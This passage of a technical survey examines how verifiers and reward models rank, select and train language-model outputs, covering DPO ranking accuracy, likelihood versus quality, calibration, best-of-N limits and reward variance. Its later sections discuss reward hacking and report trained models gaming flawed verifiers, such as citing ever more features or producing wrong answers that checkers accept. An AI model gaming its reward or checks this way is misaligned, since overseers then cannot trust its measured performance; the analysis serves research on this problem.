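Chen and colleagues traced the remaining gap to the DPO loss. Let c be the logarithm of the ratio between the reference model's probability for the rejected response and its probability for the preferred one. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. With β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.127 if c is 20, and to 0.007 if c is 50. Training can therefore lower the loss a lot without correcting the order. When they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, fewer than a tenth of the wrongly ranked training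 pairs had become correctly ranked by the time the validation loss was lowest.

Haldar and colleagues' newer results are a little better, though they too come from small models. They had five model configurations answer each prompt, ranked the answers with a separate reward model, and kept only prompts with clear gaps between adjacent answers. They compared this ranking with one based on log-probability per token. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B ordered 67.9% of pairs correctly, and training specifically on rankings raised this to about 70%. The share of prompts on which it ordered all five answers correctly rose from 3% to about 5%. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the share of correct pairs rose from 51.6% to 56.7% at best.

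A model's answers can improve much more than its ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that its probabilities put in the right order. With one of Haldar and colleagues' methods, Qwen2.5-1.5B's ranking accuracy rose from 48.6% to 55.4%, while a language-model judge preferred its new answers to the untrained model's 81% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that the two measures could move in opposite directions. Early in training, Pythia's ranking accuracy rose along with the rate at which a judge preferred its answers. Once the model had moved far from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while that rate fell.

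None of these models is the ideal π*, so the measurements do not refute the premise. They do suggest that the probabilities of a model trained to stand in for π* would be a poor guide to quality.

### Many ways to write the same answer

So far each response has counted as a separate answer, but different database queries can return the same rows. Two such queries may use different names for the same table, join the tables in a different order, or take the district's name from different tables.

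Suppose π* assigns probability 0.10 to each of six equivalent correct queries, 0.15 to one wrong query, and the remaining 0.25 to many others, each with very little. A draw from π* is correct at least 60% of the time. Yet the wrong query is the most probable response, so a reward that meets the ordering condition cannot score any of the correct ones above it. A loop that ends on the wrong query has reached d = 0.

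If π* is the regularised optimum, lowering β helps here as well. Let the correct queries have r = 1 and the wrong one r = 0. If π* gives each correct query 0.10 and the wrong one 0.15 at β = 1, the reference policy gave the wrong query about 4.1 times the probability of each correct one. Each correct query becomes more probable than the wrong one when β falls below 0.71. But the more ways there are to write the correct answer, the smaller each one's share, and the lower β has to be. If the same total of 0.60 were spread over 600 correct variants at 0.001 each, β would have to be below 0.17.

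The penalty also preserves the reference's relative probabilities among responses with equal rewards, at any β, because the factor exp(r/β) is the same for all of them. If π_ref produces one alias ten times as often as another, π* does too.

### Length and the environment

The problem with single strings is worse for full trajectories. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.12, one of 200 tokens has a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a run of 20,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁹¹⁵. One can still compare such numbers through their logarithms, but d is practically zero for every long run, whether it succeeded or not.

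Short responses have an advantage unrelated to quality. A correct query of 30 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of 0.04, while a wrong one of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has 0.11. Similarly, an agent's response can be more probable if it gives up after two steps than if it works through the whole task. Dividing the log-probability by the length would rank these two queries correctly. But Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from the length-normalised likelihood, so it is unclear what policy the normalised numbers describe.

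A run's probability also includes factors from the environment, so two equally good runs can have very different probabilities. Suppose two successful runs both have action probabilities that multiply to 0.1. In one, the server replies normally, which happens 99% of the time. In the other, the server fails, which happens 1% of the time, and the agent recovers. The second run is 99 times less probable, although recovering from a failure is, if anything, more impressive.

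### Likelihood and quality in generated text

Text generation researchers ran into a similar problem before agents became common. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers rated responses on a five-point scale, and on average the best ones were not the most probable. Researchers had often assumed that a language model gives better text a higher probability. Probability was a good guide to quality over much of its range, but extremely probable texts tended to be repetitive or nonsensical, which the paper calls the likelihood trap.

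*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes that good text contains about as much information as the model's output does on average. A biased coin shows why the average can be far from the most probable case. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Any particular sequence with 70 heads is about 100 billion times less probable, but there are so many such sequences that a real one will almost certainly have close to 70 heads. Similarly, a perfect model of expert writing could have a short, bland reply as its most probable response, with excellent replies spread over a vast number of strings.

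Tan and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 7B trained with human feedback to generate 50,000 responses to 1,000 prompts under 25 sampling settings, and scored each response with a reward model. They compared each response's reward with its log-probability under π_ref, here the model before that training. The rank correlation across individual responses was 0.38, but across large collections of responses, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.93.

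The reversal follows from the formula for the optimal policy, log π* = log π_ref + r/β − log Z. In a large sample from π*, the average of log π* is close to a fixed value, so if one large sample has a lower average log π_ref than another, its average reward must be higher.

The figure for single responses is more relevant here because a selection loop compares single responses. A rank correlation of 0.38 means that roughly 63% of pairs are in the right order, if both quantities follow a normal distribution. The correlation also covers responses to different prompts, which a loop never compares. So probability under a language model carries some information about quality, but far too little to support a condition that allows no exceptions.

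### Replacing the probability in the condition

The no-decline proof uses only one property of π*, that a higher score means a higher π*. The same proof works for any other quantity with this property, so whether its conclusion is useful depends on which quantity we choose.

One candidate is the ratio π*/π_ref. If the score R puts responses in the same order as r, the ratio never falls. Using the logarithm of the ratio, the distance from the best response becomes

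[r(x, y*) − r(x, ŷ)] / β

In the example with β = 1, this distance drops from 1 to 0 when the loop replaces the middle response with the best. Chen and colleagues prefer probabilities to the ratio because people sample from the trained policy. That is a good reason when the policy writes the answer, but a selection loop never samples from π*.

Using the ratio makes the guarantee correct but almost trivial. Since the ratio rises and falls with r, the guarantee is now that a loop whose score agrees with r never lowers r. π* no longer matters, and the guarantee depends only on whether R agrees with r.

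The environment's probabilities also cancel in the ratio, since they are the same under both policies. As a result, the ratio may not reflect whether a run succeeded. Suppose an agent sends the same request in two runs, and the server answers in one and times out in the other. Both runs have the same ratio because the actions are the same, although only one succeeded.

Another option is to add up the probabilities of all trajectories that lead to the same outcome, which is how Sinha and colleagues define an outcome's probability. The six correct queries then count as one outcome with probability 0.60, against 0.15 for the wrong one. Length also matters less, because an outcome that agents reach through many long runs gets the sum of their probabilities. The guarantee becomes that the outcome's probability never falls. The loop may still swap one correct query for another, but the user would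 not notice a difference.

Grouping responses by outcome requires a test for when two responses have the same outcome. For queries, one can compare the returned rows, but an incorrect query that happens to return the right rows would then be grouped with the correct ones. It is hard to say what the test would be for an essay or a large program.

In their database experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues ran all the candidate queries that refinement had produced, grouped them by result and picked one from the largest group. This estimates the most probable outcome under their generator, not under π*, so if the generator usually misreads a question, the largest group will usually be wrong.

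Grouping does not remove the influence of the reference either. If the three responses in the earlier example lead to three different outcomes, the numbers stay the same and the best outcome still comes second. Sinha and colleagues' training method would remove the advantage of already being common by dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. If the rewards are non-negative and not all zero, the policy that gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward is then a stationary point, where training no longer changes the probabilities. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. For this policy, Chakraborty and colleagues' original equation holds with f(p) = p, so the reward ranks outcomes exactly as the policy does.

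They tested the method on a grid with several equally good regions. In two dimensions, a standard training method put most of its probability on one region and ended 0.028 from the target distribution, while the corrected method covered all the regions and ended 0.003 from it. In four dimensions the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. GX-Chen et al. also rescale rewards so that the target has substantial probability in all high-reward regions. Both methods change training, so they don't help a user who can only sample from a black-box model.

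The most direct choice is to replace π* with the chance that the response succeeds, which is 1 or 0 for a finished response and a clear test of success. If no failed response ever scores above a successful one, the loop never replaces a successful response with a failed one. Equivalent queries, long runs and server failures cause no difficulty, because this guarantee doesn't depend on how probable the response was. However, the guarantee is no longer linked to an optimal policy, and it ignores differences between successful responses, such as one query being much slower than another.

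The same idea applies to unfinished runs. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), which studies agents that fix software, defines an action's value as the probability that it eventually leads to a resolved task, which depends on how the agent continues. Suppose rewriting a whole module leads to success 80% of the time if a strong model continues and 20% if a weak one does, while a small patch succeeds half the time with either. The strong model should then rewrite the module and the weak one should patch it, so a verifier that ranks these actions correctly for one model ranks them wrongly for the other.

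## Correct order compared with accuracy, calibration and scale

Given a standard for comparing responses, whether success or some true reward r, a score R can agree with it in several ways. It can put responses in the right order, match their chances of success, or correctly measure how much better one is than another. A score can do one of these without the others, and selecting, accepting and training don't all depend on the same one.

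### Four scores for the same answers

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a task, equally often. Kind A is correct 90% of the time, kind B 50% and kind C 10%. The table gives four scores a verifier might assign to them.

| Score | A | B | C | Pairs of kinds in the right order | Calibrated | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3 of 3 | yes | 0.107 |
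| Squeezed | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 3 of 3 | no | 0.00007 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 of 3 | yes | 0 |
| Top-only | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2 of 3 | no | 0.107 |

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call a learned reward order-consistent if, for any two task–response pairs,

[R(x₁, y₁) − R(x₂, y₂)] · [r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)] > 0

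This amounts to the stronger form of the ordering condition, with a strictly increasing f, except that r takes the place of π* and the two responses may belong to different tasks. (Read literally, it also forbids two responses of equal quality, so it only makes sense for pairs that differ in r.)

Nobody observes r directly, so Sun and colleagues aim for agreement with human labels. They assume that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. In one of their examples, annotators label only about 67.5% of pairs correctly, so even a perfect ranking would agree with only that share of the labels.

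Accuracy is the share of pairs that a reward ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie in the score as correct only if the true rewards also tie. The constant score therefore has an accuracy of zero here, although it meets the ordering condition. Accuracy also depends on where the pairs come from. One reward model in that paper ranked 76.2% of pairs correctly on responses from a public dataset, but only 58.7% on responses from the model it would be used to train. A selection loop also scores its own model's responses, so accuracy on those responses is the relevant figure.

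Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, call a score calibrated if, for every p,

Pr(correct | R = p) = p

The constant score passes this test because half of all answers are correct. Kiyani and colleagues therefore also look for sharpness, meaning that scores are often close to 0 or 1. Even a calibrated and fairly sharp score will misrank some answers. If we draw one A and one B, the A is wrong and the B is right 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5), but the calibrated score still ranks the A higher.

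*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* uses a looser notion, the conditional success probability h*(s) = Pr(correct | R = s). Calibration is the special case h*(s) = s. For the squeezed score, h* is 0.9 at 0.52, 0.5 at 0.51 and 0.1 at 0.50, so knowing h* is enough to convert the squeezed score back into the calibrated one. The calibrated score can't be recovered from the constant score, which gives every response the same value.

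A verifier can do well on metrics computed over many tasks even if it gives every response to the same task the same score. Suppose a model solves an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and the verifier gives 0.9 to every response to the easy task and 0.1 to every response to the hard one. This verifier is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC over the two tasks together is 0.90, where AUC is the chance that a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. But it can't help choose between two attempts at the same task.

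### Selecting and accepting

If a sample contains an A, the top-only score ranks the best response first, which is all best-of-N needs. A sample of four contains no A about 20% of the time, and the score may then choose a C over a B. A sample of 32 almost always contains an A. Refinement with this score can also move from a B to a C before the first A is found.

Neither method depends on the scores' exact values. Selecting with the squeezed score works exactly as well as selecting with the calibrated one, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for best-of-N.

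Accepting every answer above some threshold is different, because the rule looks at one answer at a time. With a threshold of 0.8, the calibrated score lets the A answers through and the squeezed score lets nothing through. Kiyani and colleagues study a system that can accept a response, reject it, or pay for a reliable check, for instance by a person. If a check costs 1 and the score is calibrated, the best choice at score p is the cheapest of

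- checking, at 1
- accepting, at λ₁(1 − p)/α₀
- rejecting, at λ₂p/α₁

where α₀ and α₁ are the shares of incorrect and correct responses, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the penalties for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. With α₀ = α₁ = 0.5 and both penalties at 2, accepting costs 4(1 − p) and rejecting costs 4p. The system should then accept above 0.75, reject below 0.25 and check everything in between. With the calibrated score it accepts A, rejects C and checks only B. With the constant score it has to check every answer.

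*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* asks when a candidate is worth an expensive check, if the search ends only once a check succeeds. Let drawing and scoring a candidate cost c, and let a check cost v. The best policy checks a candidate when h* exceeds a threshold τ that solves

v · E[max(h*(R) − τ, 0)] = τ · c

The expected total cost is v/τ. With the costs in the paper's experiments, c = 1 per draw and v = 10 per check, the three kinds of answer give τ ≈ 0.69. It is therefore best to check only A answers, at an average cost of 14.4 per correct answer. An A answer takes three draws on average, so finding and checking one costs 13 on average. A answers are correct nine times in ten, so the average cost per correct answer is 13/0.9 ≈ 14.4.

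This rule requires h*, which users rarely know. As long as h* never falls as the score rises, the paper's algorithm can work from ranks alone. It draws a growing pool of candidates and checks the highest-ranked ones first. Its expected cost is provably at most 154 times the optimum. In the experiments, its cost was about three times a lower bound on mathematics problems and four times on programming problems, where the lower bound was computed by choosing each trial's budget in hindsight. So correct order is enough if a reliable check confirms the answer before the user gets it. Without that check, the user needs to know how likely an answer with a score of 0.8 is to be correct.

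### Ordering responses does not order policies

Training favors some policies over others, but a correct order of responses does not determine which of two policies is better. Suppose the best, middling and worst responses to a task are worth 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that always gives the middling response averages 0.6, while one that gives the best response half the time and the worst half the time averages 0.5. If the middling response were worth 0.3 instead, the order of the responses would be the same, but the first policy would average 0.3 and the second would still average 0.5.

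Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built a formal definition on reversals of this kind. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected reward under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The rewards (1, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0.3, 0) are a hackable pair, even though they agree on every comparison between two responses.

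Skalse and colleagues show that if the set contains all policies, including random ones, two non-constant rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically. For single responses, if both rewards are scaled so that the worst response is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, a policy that gives the best response with probability λ and the worst otherwise is worth λ under both. If a middling response is worth 0.6 under one reward and 0.3 under the other, the rewards disagree about whether it is better than that policy for any λ in between, such as 0.45. To prevent this, every response must have the same scaled value under both rewards, so the original rewards can differ only by a rescaling and a shift. Restricting the set to policies that are close to optimal or close to deterministic doesn't avoid this result.

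Unhackability is easier to satisfy on finite sets of policies, where Skalse and colleagues prove that there are always pairs of rewards that are unhackable but not equivalent. This is why correct order is enough for selection. A loop that holds one response and considers another is comparing two policies of the form "always return this response". On the set of such policies, two rewards are unhackable exactly when neither reverses the other's ranking of any pair of responses. This is the slightly weaker form of the ordering condition, which uses quality in place of π*.

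Best-of-N's output is random, but if the reward orders responses correctly, selection only shifts probability towards better ones. With three equally likely responses, best-of-2 returns the best one 5/9 of the time, the middling one 3/9 and the worst 1/9. If the best is worth 1 and the worst 0, the average value rises from 0.53 to 0.76 when the middling response is worth 0.6, and from 0.43 to 0.66 when it is worth 0.3.

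The problem can arise without any training, when an agent has to choose a strategy before knowing how it will turn out. A cautious patch might reliably fix half of a bug, while a rewrite might fix all of it or break the program. Even a verifier that ranks finished runs perfectly can favor the wrong strategy if it assigns the wrong value to half a fix.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if a reversal exists anywhere, even if training never finds it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy but its optimal policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The pair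 in the example is not hackable in this sense, because always giving the best response is optimal under both rewards.

The distances between rewards still affect the path training takes, because they determine which responses have a positive advantage, meaning a reward above the average. If the three responses start out equally likely, the middle one is 0.07 above the average when it scores 0.6 and 0.13 below it when it scores 0.3. Training therefore starts by making that response more common in the first case and rarer in the second.

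### A perfectly accurate reward that teaches slowly

Razin and colleagues showed that a reward can rank every pair correctly and still train a model very slowly. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number per response, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the number for response y is π(y|x) times the response's advantage. The squared length of the full gradient is the sum of the squares of these products, which is at most the variance of the reward because π(y|x)² ≤ π(y|x). A reward with little variance therefore gives a small gradient, however it orders the responses. In the table of four scores, the squeezed score gives a gradient 40 times smaller than the calibrated one.

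Multiplying the squeezed score by 40 would fix that, and Razin and colleagues put their rewards on a common scale for this reason. Rescaling helps less when a reward gives nearly equal scores to everything the model is likely to write and differs widely only on text that the model almost never produces. Such a reward can have perfect accuracy and a wide range but hardly any variance across the model's likely responses.

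Razin and colleagues show that a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly, because the higher derivatives shrink along with it. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies this lower bound by ten. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow in cases where training with a reward that ranks almost every pair wrongly is fast. The inaccurate reward only has to score one good response far above the rest. They further prove that the better of two rewards can depend on the model being trained, because a reward may give clearly different scores to one model's usual responses but not to another's. The last two results assume the simple policy above, and all the theorems assume exact gradients.

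In their experiments, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences and made a sixth reward by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They then trained Pythia-2.8B with each of the six.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
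| Learned from other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, pushed together | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the pushed-together reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the learned rewards worked better than ArmoRM itself. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. The correlation for accuracy is negative partly because the comparison includes a reward designed to be accurate but raise the true reward slowly.

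High variance was not enough by itself either. Among four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance increased that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. With long enough training, the true reward also levelled off sooner under the learned rewards, and sometimes fell. A high-variance reward therefore helps mostly by speeding up improvement within a limited training budget. For best-of-N, ArmoRM with its scores pushed together would have been as good as the original.

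Some training methods remove part of this problem. GRPO, a common one, samples a group of responses to each task, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Hou (2026) points out in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that replacing R with aR + b, for positive a, then leaves the normalized rewards unchanged. This would fix the squeezed score, but the rewards (1, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0.3, 0) would still push the middle response in opposite directions.

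### The same verifier in both jobs

Verifiers that are about equally good at selection can differ greatly as training rewards. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui et al., 2025) compared two learned verifiers for agents that fix software. When used to select among attempts, the first raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 percentage points and the second by 4.5. When used as training rewards, the first led to steady improvement, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

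The better teacher had an AUC 0.095 higher and a calibration error about a third as large, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. The AUC was also calculated across 16,000 runs from 500 tasks, so part of the gap may come from telling easy tasks from hard ones. That ability would not help a training method that compares attempts at the same task, as the one used here did.

A calibrated reward does not always give the same expected gradient as the true success labels, although Shum and colleagues also argue that it does. A constant score equal to the success rate is calibrated but gives no gradient. Calibration is also not necessary for the expected gradients to match, because adding 0.3 to every score breaks calibration but leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

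For selection, their results suggest that calibration hardly matters. They trained verifiers on different mixtures of successful and failed runs and tested them on 32 attempts per task by Qwen3-Coder-Max. The verifier trained on two successes per failure had a calibration error of 0.121, and the runs it selected solved 71.0% of tasks. The one trained on one success per eight failures had an error of 0.541, and its selected runs solved 70.6%.

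Hou found a verifier that worked poorly for selecting responses but well for training. He took an exact checker for school mathematics problems, reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, and used it for both purposes with a one-billion-parameter model. Best-of-32 accuracy fell from 77.2% to 53.1%. Accuracy without selection was 20.9%, so selection lost 43% of its gain. Training kept 91% of its gain in one run and 106% in the other. With 30% of verdicts reversed, selection kept only 14% of its gain. Training kept 61% and 83%, measured on a different set of questions.

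With an error rate of ε, the expected reward is 1 − ε for a correct answer and ε for a wrong one. At a 10% error rate, these are 0.9 and 0.1, so the order is still correct on average. If the errors are random, they largely cancel over thousands of samples. But best-of-N selection gets only one set of verdicts per question. If one of 32 answers is correct, the noisy checker accepts on average 0.9 correct answers and 3.1 wrong ones, and best-of-N picks among them at random. The study is small, with two runs per setting, but the gap at a 10% error rate is too large to put down to chance.

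Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested systematic errors in verifiers. Their models had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that decided the outcome. A program could compute those features exactly, so it could serve as an exact verifier. They trained models of about four billion parameters with rewards from this verifier and from flawed versions of it. Exact rewards raised explanation quality from 0.731 to 0.871 on average.

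- A verifier with one access rule missing gave scores that were 0.31 to 0.38 too low but mostly in the right order. Quality still reached 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs.
- A verifier that gave credit for relevant features, with no penalty for irrelevant ones, brought quality down to 0.692, because the model learned to cite more and more features.
- A verifier that checked only the final decision soon gave every explanation the full score. In 137 of 150 training steps there was nothing to learn from, and quality ended at 0.714.

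Wrong score levels thus did little harm when the order remained correct, and training with a verifier whose scores did not vary produced almost no learning. Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. At the same rate of these errors, and after adjusting for steps without a signal, verifiers that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size.

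Accuracy can still predict training results well. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers in mathematics and engineering, compared verifiers' accuracy with the performance of models trained on their verdicts. The relation was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.937 for 8-billion-parameter models and 0.920 for 14-billion-parameter ones. This need not conflict with Razin and colleagues' result, because the scores of a verifier that only passes or fails answers are already as far apart as they can be, so such verifiers differ mainly in accuracy.

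*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found a much weaker link, also in mathematics. Verifiers fine-tuned on labelled answers were far better than general-purpose models at judging a fixed set of answers. But they gave little improvement over a simple rule-based checker when used as training rewards, because the model being trained found wrong answers that they accepted.

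## What theory says about selecting with an imperfect verifier

Chakraborty and colleagues support their claim about true verifiers by citing *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025). That paper proved that training with correct reward labels can beat training on an expert's solutions, by a margin that grows with the length of the answer. The theorem does not cover selection with a verifier that makes mistakes, which other papers have analysed.

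### Reward labels against expert solutions

Setlur and colleagues compare two ways to train a model, each with n examples. A verifier-free method imitates n correct solutions written by an expert. A verifier-based method draws n solutions from the model itself and gets a correct reward label for each. In both cases the trained model may write up to H tokens per problem.

The reward depends on speed as well as correctness. Each token receives a reward of 0 until the solution reaches the right answer and 1 from then on. With H = 1,000, a solution that reaches it after 300 tokens receives a total reward of about 700, and one that never reaches it receives 0.

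The result needs two properties of the base model, the one that training starts from:

- **Heterogeneity**, σ, is large when the model's correct solutions take very different numbers of tokens. Formally, σ² adds up, over the steps of a solution, the variance in the expert's expected future reward across the model's possible next tokens.
- **Anti-concentration** means that the model has at least some fixed chance c of writing a solution whose reward beats its own average by σ√κ. Here κ limits how far the expert's policy may be from the base model.

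Imitation works less well when the expert's solutions are heterogeneous. All of them are correct, but some are quick and some are slow, and without labels the learner can't tell which habits to copy. Several different experts could have produced the same n solutions, so in the worst case the learner falls short of the expert by at least about σ/√n, which is H/√n when σ grows in proportion to H.

Anti-concentration helps the verifier-based method because some of the model's solutions are then clearly better than its average, and the labels identify them. Setlur and colleagues' algorithm finds all the verifiers that fit the labels well, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. That policy's shortfall is at most about H/(cn), ignoring a logarithmic factor.

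If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall is about √H and the second stays constant, so the gap between them grows as √H. Ignoring constant factors, the shortfalls are 100 and 1 when H = n = 10,000, and 200 and 1 when H = n = 40,000.

The experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. The verifier-free models imitated texts containing several wrong attempts followed by a correct one. The verifier-based method was best-of-N with a trained verifier. To reach the same accuracy, it needed about an eighth of the tokens and about a sixth of the training data. Imitation was 2.1 percentage points better on the least heterogeneous problems, but best-of-N was 2.6 points better on the middle group and 4.7 points better on the most heterogeneous one.

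This is good evidence that rewards are worth having, but it supports Chakraborty and colleagues only indirectly. The labels in the theorem are always correct, so it doesn't compare accurate labels with inaccurate ones. The theorem also doesn't involve the ordering condition. It bounds the trained verifier's average error, and a verifier with a small average error can still misrank some pairs. Setlur and colleagues also did not test agents, and their model of text generation leaves out the environment's outputs.

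One of their smaller experiments does suggest that the verifier's accuracy matters. In a toy task where the model had to produce a hidden sequence, reinforcement learning nearly matched the expert until the token budget became large. The authors think it then fell behind because the trained verifier had become less accurate.

### How many accepted responses are right

Let p be the probability that a response is right. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of right responses that the verifier accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of wrong ones that it accepts. If p = 0.2, then 200 of 1,000 responses are right and 800 are wrong. With TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.1, the verifier accepts 180 right responses and 80 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted responses are right. In general the share is

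p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

which Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, obtain from Bayes' rule. On a harder task with p = 0.02, the same verifier accepts 18 right responses and 98 wrong ones, and only about 16% of the accepted responses are right.

When p is lower, the verifier would have to be stricter for accepted responses to be as likely to be right. The odds that an accepted response is right equal p/(1 − p) times TPR/FPR. At p = 0.2, a TPR/FPR of 9 turns odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4. At p = 0.02, the starting odds are 1 to 49, so TPR/FPR would have to be about 110 to reach 9 to 4. With TPR still at 0.9, the verifier could accept only 0.8% of wrong responses instead of 10%.

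More attempts do not remove this ceiling. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that draws N responses and returns a random one of those the verifier accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. Writing s for the probability that the verifier accepts a response, the chance of returning a right one is

(p·TPR / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share above, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts anything. With TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.1, this gives:

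| N | p = 0.2: at least one right response | p = 0.2: returns a right one | p = 0.02: at least one right response | p = 0.02: returns a right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 87% | 16% |

False positives matter less when N, the number of draws, is small. Iyengar shows that they lower the success rate by at most N times the false-positive rate. With a rate of 0.1% and ten draws, the loss is at most one percentage point.

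The formula applies to one task at a time, and applying it to an average over tasks can mislead. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Asking the verifier several times and taking the majority verdict can raise or lower the ceiling. Suppose a language-model judge accepts each right answer 90% of the time. A quarter of the wrong answers are convincing, and the judge accepts these 70% of the time and never accepts the others. One call then gives TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.175. With very many calls, the majority verdict accepts every right answer and every convincing wrong one, so TPR = 1 and FPR = 0.25. If half of all answers are right (p = 0.5), the share of accepted answers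 that are right falls from 84% to 80%.

Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the ceiling exactly when they multiply the false positive rate by a larger factor than the true positive rate. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

### Weaker models and the cost of wrong answers

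Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the tests that come with these benchmarks as the verifier, then used much larger sets of tests to check which of the accepted programs were correct.

The weaker the model, the smaller the share of its accepted programs that were correct. For several models, this share was below the single-attempt success rate of GPT-4o, a stronger model, so they could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

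Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. A simpler explanation, from the formula, is that a weaker model writes more wrong programs, so a larger share of its accepted programs are wrong even if each wrong one is no more likely to pass. If the tests accept every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones, 98% of accepted programs are correct at p = 0.8, but only 81% at p = 0.3.

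Iyengar's measurements favour the simpler explanation. He found that a strong model's wrong programs pass the tests more often than a weak model's, so the FPR rises with ability. A larger share of the strong model's accepted programs can still be correct, because it writes fewer wrong ones. If 80% of its programs are correct (p = 0.8) and the FPR is 30%, 93% of its accepted programs are correct.

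Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They scored a correct program as 1, no program as 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests as a loss of between 0 and 8. When that loss was above 0, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero, even though the attempts themselves were not penalized. A task that takes many attempts before any program passes is probably hard, so the program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

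They regard wrongly rejected responses as less of a problem, since one can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a correct one. This is true for a verifier that never accepts a wrong response, such as a proof checker. Any other verifier affects the ceiling only through the ratio TPR/FPR, so halving the TPR lowers the ceiling as much as doubling the FPR.

### The highest scores decide

A verifier that gives scores has many possible thresholds, each with its own TPR and FPR. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. Dorner and colleagues proved that the accuracy of best-of-N on a given task depends only on p, N and this curve.

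The argument is short. Best-of-N fails when a wrong response gets the highest score. Any of the N responses can be that one, and it is wrong with probability 1 − p. If a share F of wrong responses score above it, another response scores below it with probability

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

where T(F) is the TPR at that point on the curve. All N − 1 others must do so, which gives

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

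with F running from 0 to 1. When N is large, ψ(F)^(N−1) is close to zero except near F = 0, so only the highest scores matter.

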